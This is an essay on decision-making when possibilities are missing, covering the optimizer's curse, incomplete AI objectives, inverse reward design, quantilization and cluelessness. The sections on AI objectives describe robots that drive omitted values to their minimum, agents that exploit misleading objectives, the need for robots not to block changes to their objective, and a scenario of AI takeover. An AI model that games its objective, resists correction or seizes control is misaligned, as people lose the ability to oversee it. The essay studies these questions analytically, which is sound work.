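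Nobody can plan how to respond to a discovery she can't foresee. She may still have expectations about how a discovery will affect beliefs she already has, and Steele and Stefánsson argue that these expectations have to fit her present beliefs. They call the requirement Awareness Reflection:

P(A | P⁺) = P⁺(A)

Conditional on her having the probabilities P⁺ once she is more aware, and being just as rational and well informed then as she is now, she should give A the probability that P⁺ gives it. Her present probability for A should therefore be the average of the probabilities she thinks she may end up with.

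In their example, someone is deciding whether to go to the beach. She gives sun a probability of 0.4, cloud 0.4, and some other weather she hasn't thought of 0.2. Suppose she thinks that once she identifies the other weather, her probabilities for sun and cloud will become either 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.6, with even odds. The average is still 0.4 for each, so she satisfies Awareness Reflection. But she is certain to violate reverse Bayesianism, because sun and cloud are equally likely now and one will become three times as likely as the other.

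Steele and Stefánsson defend the requirement with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each seem fair to the agent but together guarantee that she loses money. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that greater awareness will leave her 40 per cent confident of sun, yet on the assumption that it does, she is 60 per cent confident of sun now. A bookmaker sells her three tickets at prices she considers fair:

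1. £30 for a ticket that pays £100 if she ends up 40 per cent confident and it is sunny.
2. £30 for a ticket that pays £60 if she doesn't end up 40 per cent confident.
3. £10 for a ticket that pays £20 if she does.

She has paid £70. If she doesn't end up 40 per cent confident, she collects £60 and has lost £10. If she does, she collects £20, and the bookmaker offers her £40 for a promise to pay him £100 if it is sunny, which she thinks is fair at 40 per cent confidence. If it is sunny, her first ticket pays the £100 she owes, and if it isn't, she owes nothing. Either way, she keeps £60 and has again lost £10.

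The argument applies only if she can say what her future probabilities might be and how likely each one is. It also doesn't apply if she expects the experience to impair her judgement, as a drug might, or to change her outlook so completely that she doesn't trust her future self. Steele and Stefánsson accept that these conditions may rarely hold. When they do hold, the argument works even if neither she nor the bookmaker knows what the missing kind of weather is.

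A similar requirement applies to preferences. If the beachgoer prefers the beach now but predicts that she would rather stay at home once she is more aware, she should be willing to pay something to stop herself from changing her mind later. People sometimes have good reason to restrict their later choices. A father who remembers the sleepless nights may have a vasectomy so that he can't give in to a later wish for another child, because his information is more vivid now than it will be then. The beachgoer, however, would be paying to stop herself from choosing when she is better informed.

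This means that the policy-maker can't favour spraying today while predicting that she will oppose it once she understands it better. If she expects to oppose it, she has to lower the value she assigns to spraying now, which she can do in the "??" column.

### Coherence with a growing list

Each time the agent's list of possibilities grows, she needs probabilities that add up to 1 over the new list and preferences that satisfy the axioms. If she suspects that the list will grow again, she must also give that suspicion some weight and make her present views consistent with the ones she expects to have. An agent who meets these conditions can still hold almost any view on a question like geoengineering. A policy-maker who values the unknown effects of spraying at −40 rejects it, while one who values them at −20 gives spraying an expected utility of 1.6 and accepts it. Both are coherent, and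 after a real surprise either may reasonably revise far more than the part of the table where the surprise appeared.

They would disagree less if the unknown column mattered less. Steele and Stefánsson see *scenario planning* as a practical attempt to make it matter less. Planners pick the main factors that could affect the results and combine their extreme values. For future greenhouse gas emissions, two of these factors are population growth and the pace and direction of technological change. A scenario such as "large population, slow progress" leaves out nearly all detail, but the planners hope that anything they discover later will fall within one of their scenarios and leave the ranking of the options unchanged. They can still miss a factor, or find that a detail they left out of a scenario changes its value enough to reverse the choice.

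## What maximising does to factors left out of the objective

Missing a factor often does a planner no harm, because the factor may not affect her choice. But picking the option with the highest score makes harm more likely in two ways. It favours options she has overrated, and it can sacrifice whatever her score leaves out.

### The highest estimate

Suppose an agent compares three options that are each worth 0. Her estimates are unbiased, but each has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages about 0.85, so if she picks that option, she expects about 0.85 on average and gets 0. This happens because she is more likely to pick an option whose value she has overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It grows with the number of options, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat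 It* puts the average disappointment for thirty options at about two standard deviations.

The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in true value. Smith and Winkler (2007) report in a correction to the paper that a faulty simulation had made the disappointment seem to shrink much faster than it does as the differences grow. The table shows the results for three options with evenly spaced true values.

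| Gap between neighbouring options, in standard deviations | Average disappointment, 2006 | Average disappointment, corrected | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

An agent can be disappointed by an option and still have chosen well. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the curse lies in the over-optimistic estimate. In the first example, the agent lost nothing by her choice, since all three options were worth the same. If she knows equally little about every option, the one with the highest estimate is still her best choice. She can choose badly when some of her estimates are much less reliable than others.

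### Correcting for the curse

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence about an option's value and combine it with what the agent believed beforehand. Suppose that, before any analysis, she thinks the values of options like this one follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ₀. Her estimate V has a normal error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. The revised estimate is then

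v = m + [σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ²)] · (V − m)

The fraction is close to 1 when the estimate is precise and close to 0 when it is mostly noise. In the example with three worthless options, an agent who knew beforehand that such options are always worth 0 would have σ₀ = 0. She would revise all three estimates to 0 and would not be disappointed.

The correction can also change a choice. The conservationist's two-column table gave releasing the moth an expected utility of 5.2. Suppose that releases of foreign animals have been worth −3 on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and that estimates like hers have errors with a standard deviation of 6. The fraction is 16/52, or about 0.31, and the revised estimate is −3 + 0.31 × 8.2, or about −0.5. The status quo is worth 0, so she should not release the moth, even though she has not considered native plants.

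An agent with the right prior avoids the curse entirely. Her revised estimate is the average true value of an option, given all the estimates she has seen. Which option ranks highest depends only on those same estimates, so she learns nothing new about an option when it wins. An auction bidder, however, sees only her own estimate. Winning would mean that her rivals' estimates were probably lower, so she has to lower her bid further than this formula implies, as *Bayesian Estimation in Common-Value Auctions and the Winner’s Curse* explains.

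One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the correction only produces new estimates, which may suffer from the same problem. This objection is fair only if the prior is wrong. For example, if the agent facing three worthless options believes that σ₀ is 1, she halves each estimate, and half of her disappointment remains.

The right prior is hard to choose when the description is incomplete. The conservationist needs a record of past releases, which may be short or missing, and she needs to know how far off estimates like hers tend to be. The formula also assumes that errors average out to zero. If every estimate leaves out the same rare disaster, all of them are too high, and treating the error as random noise won't correct it.

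*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a stylised example in which the predicted gain from a decision can be arbitrarily large even though the real gain is zero. An analyst uses a model to choose the best level of a treatment. The model is accurate on average, the data come from randomised treatment, and the analyst evaluates the choice on a separate sample. But the model is wrong in a region with few data points, and the treatment level that looks best lies in that region.

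In better-behaved cases, the curse harms forecasts more than choices. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, finds that the best correction depends on the experimenter's goal. Predicting how well the winning option will perform requires a correction, but the raw estimates are nearly optimal for someone who only wants to avoid falling far short of the best option.

### Using up what the objective leaves out

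The second problem arises even without noise. Suppose the conservationist can divide 8 units of money between killing cactus (x) and protecting native plants (y). The true value of a division is √x + √y, but her objective includes only x.

| x | y | √x + √y | log x + log y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3.65 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 2.77 |
| 7 | 1 | 3.65 | 1.95 |
| 7.999 | 0.001 | 2.86 | −4.83 |
| 8 | 0 | 2.83 | no lower limit |

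If she starts at (1, 7), moving money from native plants to cactus control helps at first, because the first few units spent on cactus control do more good than the last few spent on native plants. Past (4, 4), each further unit moved lowers the value. An agent who maximises x keeps going to (8, 0), where the value is only 2.83. With logarithms in place of square roots, the value falls without limit as y approaches zero.

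Someone who divided the money at random, with every split equally likely, would average 3.77 when scored with the square roots. The maximiser of x does worse than that because she is good at maximising x. Money spent on native plants doesn't raise her score, so she spends none on them.

Leaving a factor out of the objective doesn't always do much harm. If the true value were √x + √y/10, then (8, 0) would be worth 2.83 and (4, 4) would be worth 2.2, so maximising x would do well. If the true value were x + y, every split would be worth 8. The loss depends on how much the omitted factor matters, how fast it becomes more valuable as it runs out, and whether it competes with the listed factor.

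The correction for noisy estimates doesn't help here, because the problem remains even if the conservationist measures x perfectly. Pulling every score towards the average in the same proportion also leaves (8, 0) ranked first. To correct the ranking, she would have to know that a high x goes with a low y, and that she cares about y.

### A theorem about AI objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result of this kind. Their subject is an AI system, the "robot", that acts on an objective written by a human. Their assumptions are these:

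1. The human cares about L attributes of the world, and her utility is continuous and rises with each of them.
2. A resource constraint limits which states are possible, and raising any attribute uses up some of the resource.
3. Each attribute has a minimum below which it can't fall.
4. The robot's objective is continuous, rises with each attribute it mentions, and mentions fewer than L of them.
5. The objective never changes, and the robot eventually pushes it as high as it can go.

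If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute that the objective leaves out is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute that the objective includes.

That alone need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. The main theorem gives a condition under which it must be one. For every level of utility, the set of possible states that reach that level must be *compact*, which here means that no attribute can rise or fall forever without the state becoming either impossible or worse than that level. If this condition holds, then for any omitted attribute and any level of utility, however low, a low enough minimum for that attribute guarantees that the robot will push the human's utility down to that level or below. The converse also holds, so without compactness there is no such general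 guarantee.

The logarithmic example fits the theorem if the two attributes are log x and log y. Neither can exceed log 8 within the budget, so the total can stay above a given level only if neither falls too far. The lower the minimum for log y, the worse the result of maximising log x.

The conclusion fails in several cases. Neither attribute can fall below zero in the square-root example, so the loss can't exceed 1.17 if the agent starts at (4, 4). If the utility is x + y, the constraint is x + y ≤ 8 and both attributes can go below zero, the compactness condition fails because the agent can keep trading one attribute for the other forever without lowering utility. The theorem also describes only where optimisation ends. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a system that recommends online content, pursuing advertising revenue and the quality of engagement at first raises the human's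 utility. Utility later falls below its starting level because content diversity and community well-being suffer. The same rise and fall occurs when the system pursues any other pair of the four attributes.

Recent work has extended the argument to objectives that are wrong in other ways. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the gap between the objective and the true goal as a random error, as in the optimizer's curse. The effect of stronger optimisation then depends on how common extreme errors are compared with extreme successes. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimisation first stops helping and then makes things worse. On this account, random error can produce the kind of decline that the conservationist sees beyond (4, 4).

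Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that earlier work had left it unclear whether such disasters would be easy to avoid. They calculate how much information about the true goal a designer must put into a fixed objective to make it safe for a very capable agent. The amount is at least

(1/p) · D

Here p is the highest chance the agent would have of bringing about any single outcome if it tried. D measures how much better the result has to be than an outcome picked without regard to the true goal. The requirement is large when p is small because the objective has to rank many backup outcomes correctly, in case the best ones turn out to be impossible.

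The number of bits required depends on the inputs. Suppose the agent must achieve a value of 0.5, an arbitrary goal would yield about 0.01, and p is one in a million. The formula then requires about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues call the requirement prohibitive because they are considering far more extreme numbers. They suggest that specifying one outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that the objective might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

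The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. This is a strong assumption, since someone who learns that a designer dislikes one blackout can infer a good deal about how the designer values others. A second version of the theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. The result is therefore a warning about goals that are hard to generalise, and it doesn't show how many human goals are like that.

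### Reading the objective as evidence

One response is to stop taking the stated objective literally. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Neither her instructions nor her test maps include lava. If the robot takes the instructions literally, it has no reason to avoid lava when it encounters some.

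Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot treat Alice's instructions as evidence of what she wants. The robot assumes that the better an objective would have made it behave *on the maps she had in mind*, by her true standards, the more likely she was to write it. An objective that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour on maps without lava, so her instructions don't favour either, and the robot remains uncertain about lava. In simulations, robots that reasoned this way drove into lava less often than robots that took the instructions literally, even when they had no separate category for lava.

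The same reasoning helps with the cactus money. Suppose the conservationist told an assistant to maximise x when the budget for native plants was fixed. She might have said this whether or not she cared about the plants, so when the assistant gains control of both budgets, he could give equal probability to her valuing √x alone and to her valuing √x + √y. The expected value of a split is then √x + ½√y, which is highest at x = 6.4 and y = 1.6. If she does care about the plants, this split is worth 3.79 to her, much better than the 2.83 she would get if all the money went to x. The assistant is still maximising expected utility, but with a better description of what she might want.

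Averaging may not be enough to keep the robot off lava. If the robot thinks that crossing lava is as likely to be worth +10 as −10, the average value is 0, and the robot will cross to save a few steps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the expected reward is equivalent to planning with the average objective, which ignores the uncertainty. Their robot instead samples several objectives that Alice might have had in mind and plans for the worst of them. The second step departs from expected utility. It makes the robot avoid lava, but it would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

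A defender of expected utility could say that +10 and −10 should not have been treated as equally likely. Most unfamiliar ground is worse for robots than dirt, and a prior that reflected this would keep the robot out of the lava without a new decision rule. But this approach needs a source for the prior, as it did with the optimizer's curse.

The method also needs the true objective to be among the candidates. If the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, and could consider only objectives that add up scores for each colour, probably none of its candidates would come close to what Alice wants. A later paper, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), states another assumption, that the designer implicitly knows the true objective. Alice knows that she doesn't want her robot in lava, but the builders of Iceland's first hydropower plant had no implicit view about carbon emissions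 for an assistant to discover. The method can't account for outcomes that nobody has conceived of.

### Changing the objective along the way

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, the human states her objective once and then leaves. But if she can stay and watch what happens, she doesn't need to list everything she cares about in advance. She can tell the robot to raise x at (1, 7), where money does the most good if spent on cactus control, then stop it at (4, 4).

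Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works more generally. At each stage the human names the attributes that would currently give her the most utility for the resource they use. If the robot lowers other attributes only to free up resources for these, any small gain by its objective is a real gain for her, and she can name new attributes before the robot goes too far. If the robot can also hold unnamed attributes fixed, she can reach the best possible state by repeatedly naming the most and the least valuable attribute at the margin. Without any restriction on how the robot works, the best outcome she can guarantee comes from switching it off at once, because it might wreck something she values for a trivial gain.

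*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares objectives to contracts, which people often leave incomplete on purpose because spelling out every case is costly or impossible, and because a court that fills a gap later will know more than the parties did when they signed. Marklund and colleagues restrict their theorem to objectives fixed in advance, and suggest that the agent should keep learning what its designer wants.

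Maximising expected utility is compatible with revising a decision. An agent who thinks she may learn something later can count the chance to change course as part of an option's value. Suppose a full release of the moth has a utility of 10 if all goes well and −60 if the moth eats native plants, with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15. Its expected utility is −0.5. A trial on an island reduces utility by 1 and would reveal which case is true before any harm occurs. Running the trial and releasing the moth only if it is safe has an expected utility of 0.85 × 10 − 1 = 7.5, so a maximiser will choose the trial.

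But she must be able to notice the harm in time and reverse it. In their proofs, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the human sees the whole state of the world and that it changes slowly compared with her reactions. They add that the robot must not hinder her from changing its objective. A moth on the mainland meets none of these conditions well. Perhaps nobody is counting the native plants it eats, it breeds faster than committees can respond, and it can't be recalled.

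### Drawing from the top fraction

The remaining response is to maximise less. For instance, an agent could settle for any option that is good enough, though that alone doesn't limit how harmful the option might be. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that does set a limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the rule, gives the example of an agent that tries to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

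Taylor's *quantilizer* starts from a distribution over actions that the designer trusts, such as what competent people tend to do. It ranks those actions by the stated objective and draws at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the highest-scoring tenth of what people do. With q = 1, it imitates them, and as q approaches 0, it picks the highest-scoring action that any of them might take.

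We can derive the limit on harm in three steps. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm from a that the objective leaves out.

1. The quantilizer discards all but a fraction q of the probability and scales up what remains so that it adds up to 1. No action's probability can therefore rise above D(a)/q.
2. The expected cost under the quantilizer is the sum of each action's cost times its probability, so it is at most Σ c(a) · D(a)/q.
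3. Since Σ c(a) · D(a) is the expected cost under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that.

Suppose people choose equally often among 1,000 trading strategies. One causes a crash that costs 1,000 and the others cost nothing, so the average cost is 1. If the crash strategy is also the most profitable, a maximiser chooses it every time, at a cost of 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 most profitable strategies, so it chooses the crash strategy 1 per cent of the time. Its expected cost is 10, which is exactly the limit of 1/q times the average cost of people's choices.

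The limit restricts harm but doesn't guarantee an improvement. If people's past choices of how to split the cactus money were spread evenly over all values of x from 0 to 8, they get 3.77 on average, while a quantilizer that draws from the top tenth by x gets 3.35. If they have always kept x between 0 and 4, a quantilizer that draws from the top quarter gets 3.99, almost the best possible. It does well in the second case because people's habits already protect the native plants.

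*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey 2019) sets out when quantilization is a good choice. If the designer knows only that the omitted factors do little expected harm under the trusted distribution and can never do good, then some quantilizer has the best guaranteed performance of any strategy, as Taylor proved. If the omitted factors can also do unlimited good, only imitation has a guarantee, because large benefits from some trusted actions may offset large harms from others in the expected value. If they can do only limited harm but unlimited good, either imitation or plain maximising has a better guarantee than quantilization.

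Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple computer games with misleading objectives. Agents trained to maximise exploited the objective in all three, scoring well on it but badly at the real task, and the quantilizers did better. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation in only one game, and the theory offered a guarantee only for a different one, pinball. The experiments therefore support limiting how far an agent maximises, but give weaker support to using quantilizers to do it.

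A cautious maximiser still maximises expected utility, but a quantilizer does not. An agent who could estimate the probability of each hidden harm would subtract the expected harm from each option's score and take the best option, without choosing at random. Quantilizing is for an agent who can't make those estimates but trusts some distribution over the options. A reply to a reader in Forethought's newsletter draws a similar contrast with ordinary risk aversion, in which each extra unit of success matters less to the agent, and which is compatible with maximising expected utility. The reply also describes how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

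A maximiser could still decide to use a quantilizer as a procedure. If she expects the highest scores to be the most misleading and cannot tell which ones are wrong, drawing at random from the top tenth may have a higher expected utility than choosing the option with the highest score. Expected utility remains her criterion, though she needs a rough idea of how her scores go wrong to choose q.

The distribution she trusts must also be trustworthy. Common practice in Australian pest control in the 1920s included releasing foreign animals, so limiting expected damage to ten times that of common practice would have given little protection. If the conservationist instead trusts only uprooting and chemicals, a quantilizer will never release an insect, which rules out both a plague of moths and the release that wiped out the prickly pear.

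## Whether missing consequences make options incomparable

### Simple and complex cluelessness

The remedies for omitted factors all required some estimate of what was missing. An agent with no good reason to accept one estimate over another may be unable to rank her options.

Philosophers call this problem *cluelessness*, and in 2016 Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds. Helping a stranger across the road delays a few drivers, which changes when some couples conceive and so which children are born. A descendant of those children may become a tyrant, but so may a descendant of the children born if nobody helps, and nothing suggests that either is more likely. Greaves calls this *simple* cluelessness and thinks an agent can treat such effects as cancelling out.

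Cluelessness is *complex* when the agent has some reasons to expect the unforeseeable effects of one option to be better than those of another, other reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Paying for mosquito nets saves children from malaria, but it may also change how fast a population grows, how rich it becomes and how much meat it eats. Some of these changes seem good and others bad, and together they may matter more than the lives saved.

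### The unawareness argument

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that unlisted consequences make people clueless about practically every choice. The post restates an argument from a 2025 sequence addressed to impartial altruists, people who want to do good and count everyone's welfare equally, however far away or far in the future. It has three premises:

1. *Normative.* To be justified in preferring A to B for its impartial consequences, an agent needs grounds for expecting that an idealised version of herself, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
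2. *Conceptual.* If her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no grounds for expecting A's idealised value to be higher than B's, lower or the same. A and B are then incomparable.
3. *Empirical.* People are unaware of so much that their understanding of any two actions' consequences is that coarse.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on the basis of its total impartial consequences.

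DiGiovanni points out that people can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate, and these can guide them even if the total consequences can't. The argument doesn't imply that nothing matters, that the unlisted consequences are bad overall, or that all actions are equally good. In reply to a reader, DiGiovanni says only that people are "probably" clueless about every pair of actions at present, and that much more evidence and better theories might change this for some pairs.

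The unawareness argument concerns only impartial consequences, so it covers fewer choices than the general case against maximising, but its conclusion is stronger. If it is right, the agent has no justified ranking of her options by their impartial consequences, so replacing expected utility with another measure of total consequences wouldn't help.

### Keeping every reasonable value

Suppose a donor is comparing two charities, A and B. A is better by 4 on the outcomes she can list, which have a total probability of 0.9. The remaining 0.1 belongs to the catch-all. If A is better by d in the unlisted outcomes, its overall lead is

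0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × d = 3.6 + 0.1d

To maximise expected utility, she has to choose a single value for d. Under the approach in DiGiovanni's 2025 sequence, she instead keeps every value that is reasonable given her evidence, so A's lead becomes a range. She prefers A only if it is ahead for every value she keeps.

| Reasonable values of d | A's overall lead | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| −30 to 30 | 0.6 to 6.6 | A is better |
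| −100 to 100 | −6.4 to 13.6 | Incomparable |

The verdict changes if the range for d extends to −36, where A's lead disappears. It also depends on how likely the unlisted outcomes are. If their probability were below about 3.8 per cent, A would still have the higher expected value for any d between −100 and 100.

In general, the agent has a set of probability functions instead of one, and prefers A to B if A's expected value is higher under all of them. Decision theorists call this rule *maximality*. Blume and colleagues' theorem used the same test for agents who don't rank every pair of options. A can pass the test even if the two options' ranges of expected value overlap. If A is worth 5 under one function and 105 under another, and B is worth 4 and 104, A is better under both.

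Incomparable options are not tied. If A and B were equally good, adding a bonus of 1 to A would make it better than B. But in the second row of the table, the bonus only moves the range to between −5.4 and 14.6, so the donor still can't rank them. For the same reason, weak evidence in favour of A usually won't be enough to rank them either.

### Heuristics and obvious verdicts

Some critics reject the first premise because people can compare actions without thinking about expected value. David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen suggested in 2020 that simple heuristics may be enough. A conservationist who follows the rule "never release an animal you cannot recapture" doesn't have to imagine what an idealised version of herself would calculate.

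DiGiovanni replies that a heuristic can't by itself explain why the action it recommends has better consequences. The conservationist's rule has some support from earlier releases that went wrong, but a donor who wants to improve the next ten thousand years has no such record. The reply seems right about preferences based on total consequences. It doesn't show that following the heuristic is irrational, because someone can have other reasons for following it, such as saving time.

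Another objection is that some actions are obviously better than others, so any argument to the contrary must have a false premise. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares the argument to radical scepticism. If people had to give up every belief they couldn't prove to a determined sceptic, they would have almost no beliefs left.

DiGiovanni answers that nobody can simply see that an action has better total consequences. That judgement has to come from weighing the consequences, and there are too many of them for an intuition about the total to be trustworthy. The comparison with scepticism would be stronger if DiGiovanni's argument relied only on the possibility of error. But DiGiovanni claims that there are substantial reasons on both sides, whereas a sceptic typically offers no evidence that the table in front of you is an illusion.

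### A money pump for incomplete preferences

An agent who can't rank A against B violates the completeness axiom, and some philosophers, including Gustafsson, argue that a trader could exploit her. Suppose the donor holds A with the bonus of 1. A trader offers her B in exchange, and since she has no preference between them, she accepts. He then offers her A without the bonus in exchange for B, and she accepts again, so she has given up the bonus for nothing in return.

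Unlike the health official who paid each time the wording changed, the donor doesn't have a definite preference for every swap, so she is free to refuse. She could follow a rule of never accepting an option worse than one she has already given up, and would then keep B when the trader makes his second offer.

The argument can rule out this defence only by assuming *decision-tree separability*, the principle that an agent must choose at each stage as if the decision began there. She would then have to ignore what she used to own. DiGiovanni finds this principle far less plausible than the normative premise.

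A drawback of the donor's rule is that if two donors both hold B and receive the same offer, one may have to refuse only because she once held A with the bonus. This is odd for someone who cares only about consequences, since her past doesn't change what either charity will do next. But following a slightly odd rule is better than accepting a certain loss. Even if the money pump argument worked, it would show only that she should have a complete ranking, not whether she should put A or B first.

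### Best guesses

The second premise conflicts with how Steele and Stefánsson's policy-maker handled geoengineering. She put a single number in the "??" column and maximised expected value. Greaves and William MacAskill similarly hold that unawareness threatens expected value no more than ordinary uncertainty does, because in both cases the agent lacks information about the consequences but can still make trade-offs.

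DiGiovanni thinks being unaware of outcomes differs from being uncertain about them, because someone who is merely uncertain can still say which outcomes she is trading off. Someone who is unaware of them can still write down −40 or −20, but if she has no more reason for one than for the other, her choice between spraying and not spraying rests on an arbitrary number. On this view, she would have the same problem even if she were comfortable with the number and wrote it down without hesitation.

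A defender can reply that a best guess is worth acting on if it is even slightly better than chance. People beat chance when they forecast difficult geopolitical events, so their guesses about which actions do more good may be slightly reliable too.

DiGiovanni points out that nobody has direct evidence of success at judging total consequences. People's guesses may reflect which possibilities occur to them, and the forecasting record is only one consideration to weigh against others. Acting on guesses that are usually right about the direction can also do harm on average. If a donor gains 10 when she is right, which happens 55 per cent of the time, and loses 15 when she is wrong, she loses 1.25 per guess on average. To rely on her guesses, she also needs to know how much she loses when they are wrong.

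This doesn't show that every reasonable range is wide. The person with the wrapped book knew the giver's taste, so she knew something about what she had failed to list. Such evidence can narrow a range without reducing it to a single number, and A needs only a range that stays above −36.

### Unknown effects that cancel out

The donor could try to avoid the problem by setting d to 0. She doesn't know whether the unlisted effects favour A or B, so perhaps she should treat the good and bad ones as cancelling out. MacAskill says something similar about how our actions change who gets born, a standard example of simple cluelessness.

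DiGiovanni objects that this balance won't hold once the donor discovers a new effect. Suppose she thinks of a new way A could do harm. This may be a sign that A has more hidden harms of the same kind. It may also be a sign that she notices harms more easily than benefits, in which case the effects still hidden may be mostly good. These two considerations would be exactly equal in strength only by coincidence, so she can't just set d to 0 again.

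One reader saw this as good news, because the donor can improve her estimate if discoveries carry information about the remaining effects. DiGiovanni answered that the information points in several directions and that the overall adjustment is unclear. That is a fair reply to someone who insists on exactly 0, but A is still the better option if the donor can show that d lies between −30 and 30. The empirical premise therefore depends on the range being wide.

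DiGiovanni gives two main reasons to think that it is. Altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that made an apparently good project look bad, which suggests that more such discoveries are coming. And even the possibilities they have listed are extremely broad. The 2025 sequence illustrates this with research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems that don't share human goals from taking power. In one calculation, the research has these effects on the long-term future:

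| Future | Change in probability (percentage points) | Value in the first calculation | Value in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems take over and colonise space | −2.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans colonise space | +1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans colonise space | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total effect of the research** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

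The only difference is how good a future under benevolent humans would be, and DiGiovanni regards both 2.0 and 0.2 as reasonable. The table covers every future, since its last row includes everything else, but its descriptions are too coarse to determine the values.

The inputs are "wild guesses", in the sequence's words, and the reversal depends on them. If a future under the AI systems were worth 0 instead of 0.7, the research would have a positive effect in both calculations. Someone who can defend a value of 0 can answer this example, though DiGiovanni would ask why 0 is less arbitrary than 0.7.

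### Everyday choices

Nobody has a complete description of the effects of taking a painkiller. Richard Ngo objects that people face the same kinds of gaps in simple decisions, where they are presumably not clueless, so it is unclear why the gaps should make them clueless about doing good.

DiGiovanni answers that comparability depends on how coarse the description is. Two options become incomparable when their ranking depends on arbitrary decisions about how to fill in the missing details. Someone with a headache understands roughly how painkillers work and has seen them succeed many times, so no reasonable way of filling in the details changes her choice. Someone trying to improve the whole future has neither that understanding nor that experience.

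This reply defends taking a painkiller to stop a headache, but not the claim that taking it makes the world better overall, because its consequences also extend into the far future. Similarly, if the argument is sound, an impartial altruist can refuse, out of compassion, to kick a puppy, but she can't justify her refusal by saying that it will do more good in total. DiGiovanni accepts such results, while many of the critics treat them as a reason to look for the false premise.

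The threshold is also hard to apply. In the donor's example it is −36, but she would have to decide whether −36 is a reasonable value for effects she can't describe. If she is unsure about that, she is also unsure whether A and B are comparable.

### The critiques competition

The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It held a week of debate on the argument from 17 to 23 August 2026 (EA Forum, *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, 2026). *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that the accompanying competition drew 76 essays. Elliott Thornley won the first prize of $2,500, and Magnus Vinding and a writer using the name "Impartial Partially" each received $1,500 for joint second.

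The judges were Andreas Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni. They saw promise in the winning essays but said the essays had not significantly changed their minds, and they withheld a special prize of up to $50,000. Their verdict is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, since one of them wrote it and another, Clifton, had worked with him on related papers.

### Thornley's coin

Thornley uses the rule for comparing ranges to object to the argument's conclusion. Suppose an agent is so clueless about a proposition X that any probability from below 1 per cent to above 99 per cent seems reasonable. She has three options. The first saves 100 people if X is true, the second saves 100 people if X is false, and the third saves one person for sure. The table shows the expected number of lives each option saves.

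| Option | X has probability 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 100 if X is true | 0.5 | 50 | 99.5 |
| Save 100 if X is false | 99.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Save one for sure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin between the first two | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Neither of the first two options beats saving one person under every probability of X, so the normative premise gives the agent no justification for preferring either of them to saving one person. Thornley's first challenge is that this is implausible, because saving one person isn't the best option under any probability of X. His second is that the coin toss beats saving one person under every probability. By DiGiovanni's own standard, the agent is justified in preferring the coin toss, so the conclusion that agents are never justified in preferring any action is false.

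The coin argument applies more generally. Given some technical conditions, if an option isn't best under any of the agent's probability functions, some random mixture of the other options has higher expected value under all of them. Thornley therefore recommends avoiding such options and choosing one that is uniquely best under at least one function. To find one, the agent can ask what probabilities she would give if forced to, and then use them to maximise expected value.

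It is less clear which real options this rules out. Thornley gave the example of donating $5 to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, arguing that no amount of reflection would show $5 to be better than both $4.99 and $5.01. A reader pointed out that $5 could still tie with them for best, and the theorem doesn't exclude options that tie. Thornley agreed that the test fails and that identifying the excluded options is much harder than the essay had suggested.

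Clifton raised two further doubts. First, being best under one probability function is very weak support for an option that looks terrible under another. Second, the coin creates a conflict over time. The agent prefers the plan before tossing the coin, but if it lands heads, she has no preference for carrying the plan out, because she can't rank saving 100 people if X is true against saving one for sure. Thornley replied that avoiding this conflict means giving up one of the principles behind the argument, such as the principle that an option is better if it has a higher expected value under every reasonable probability function.

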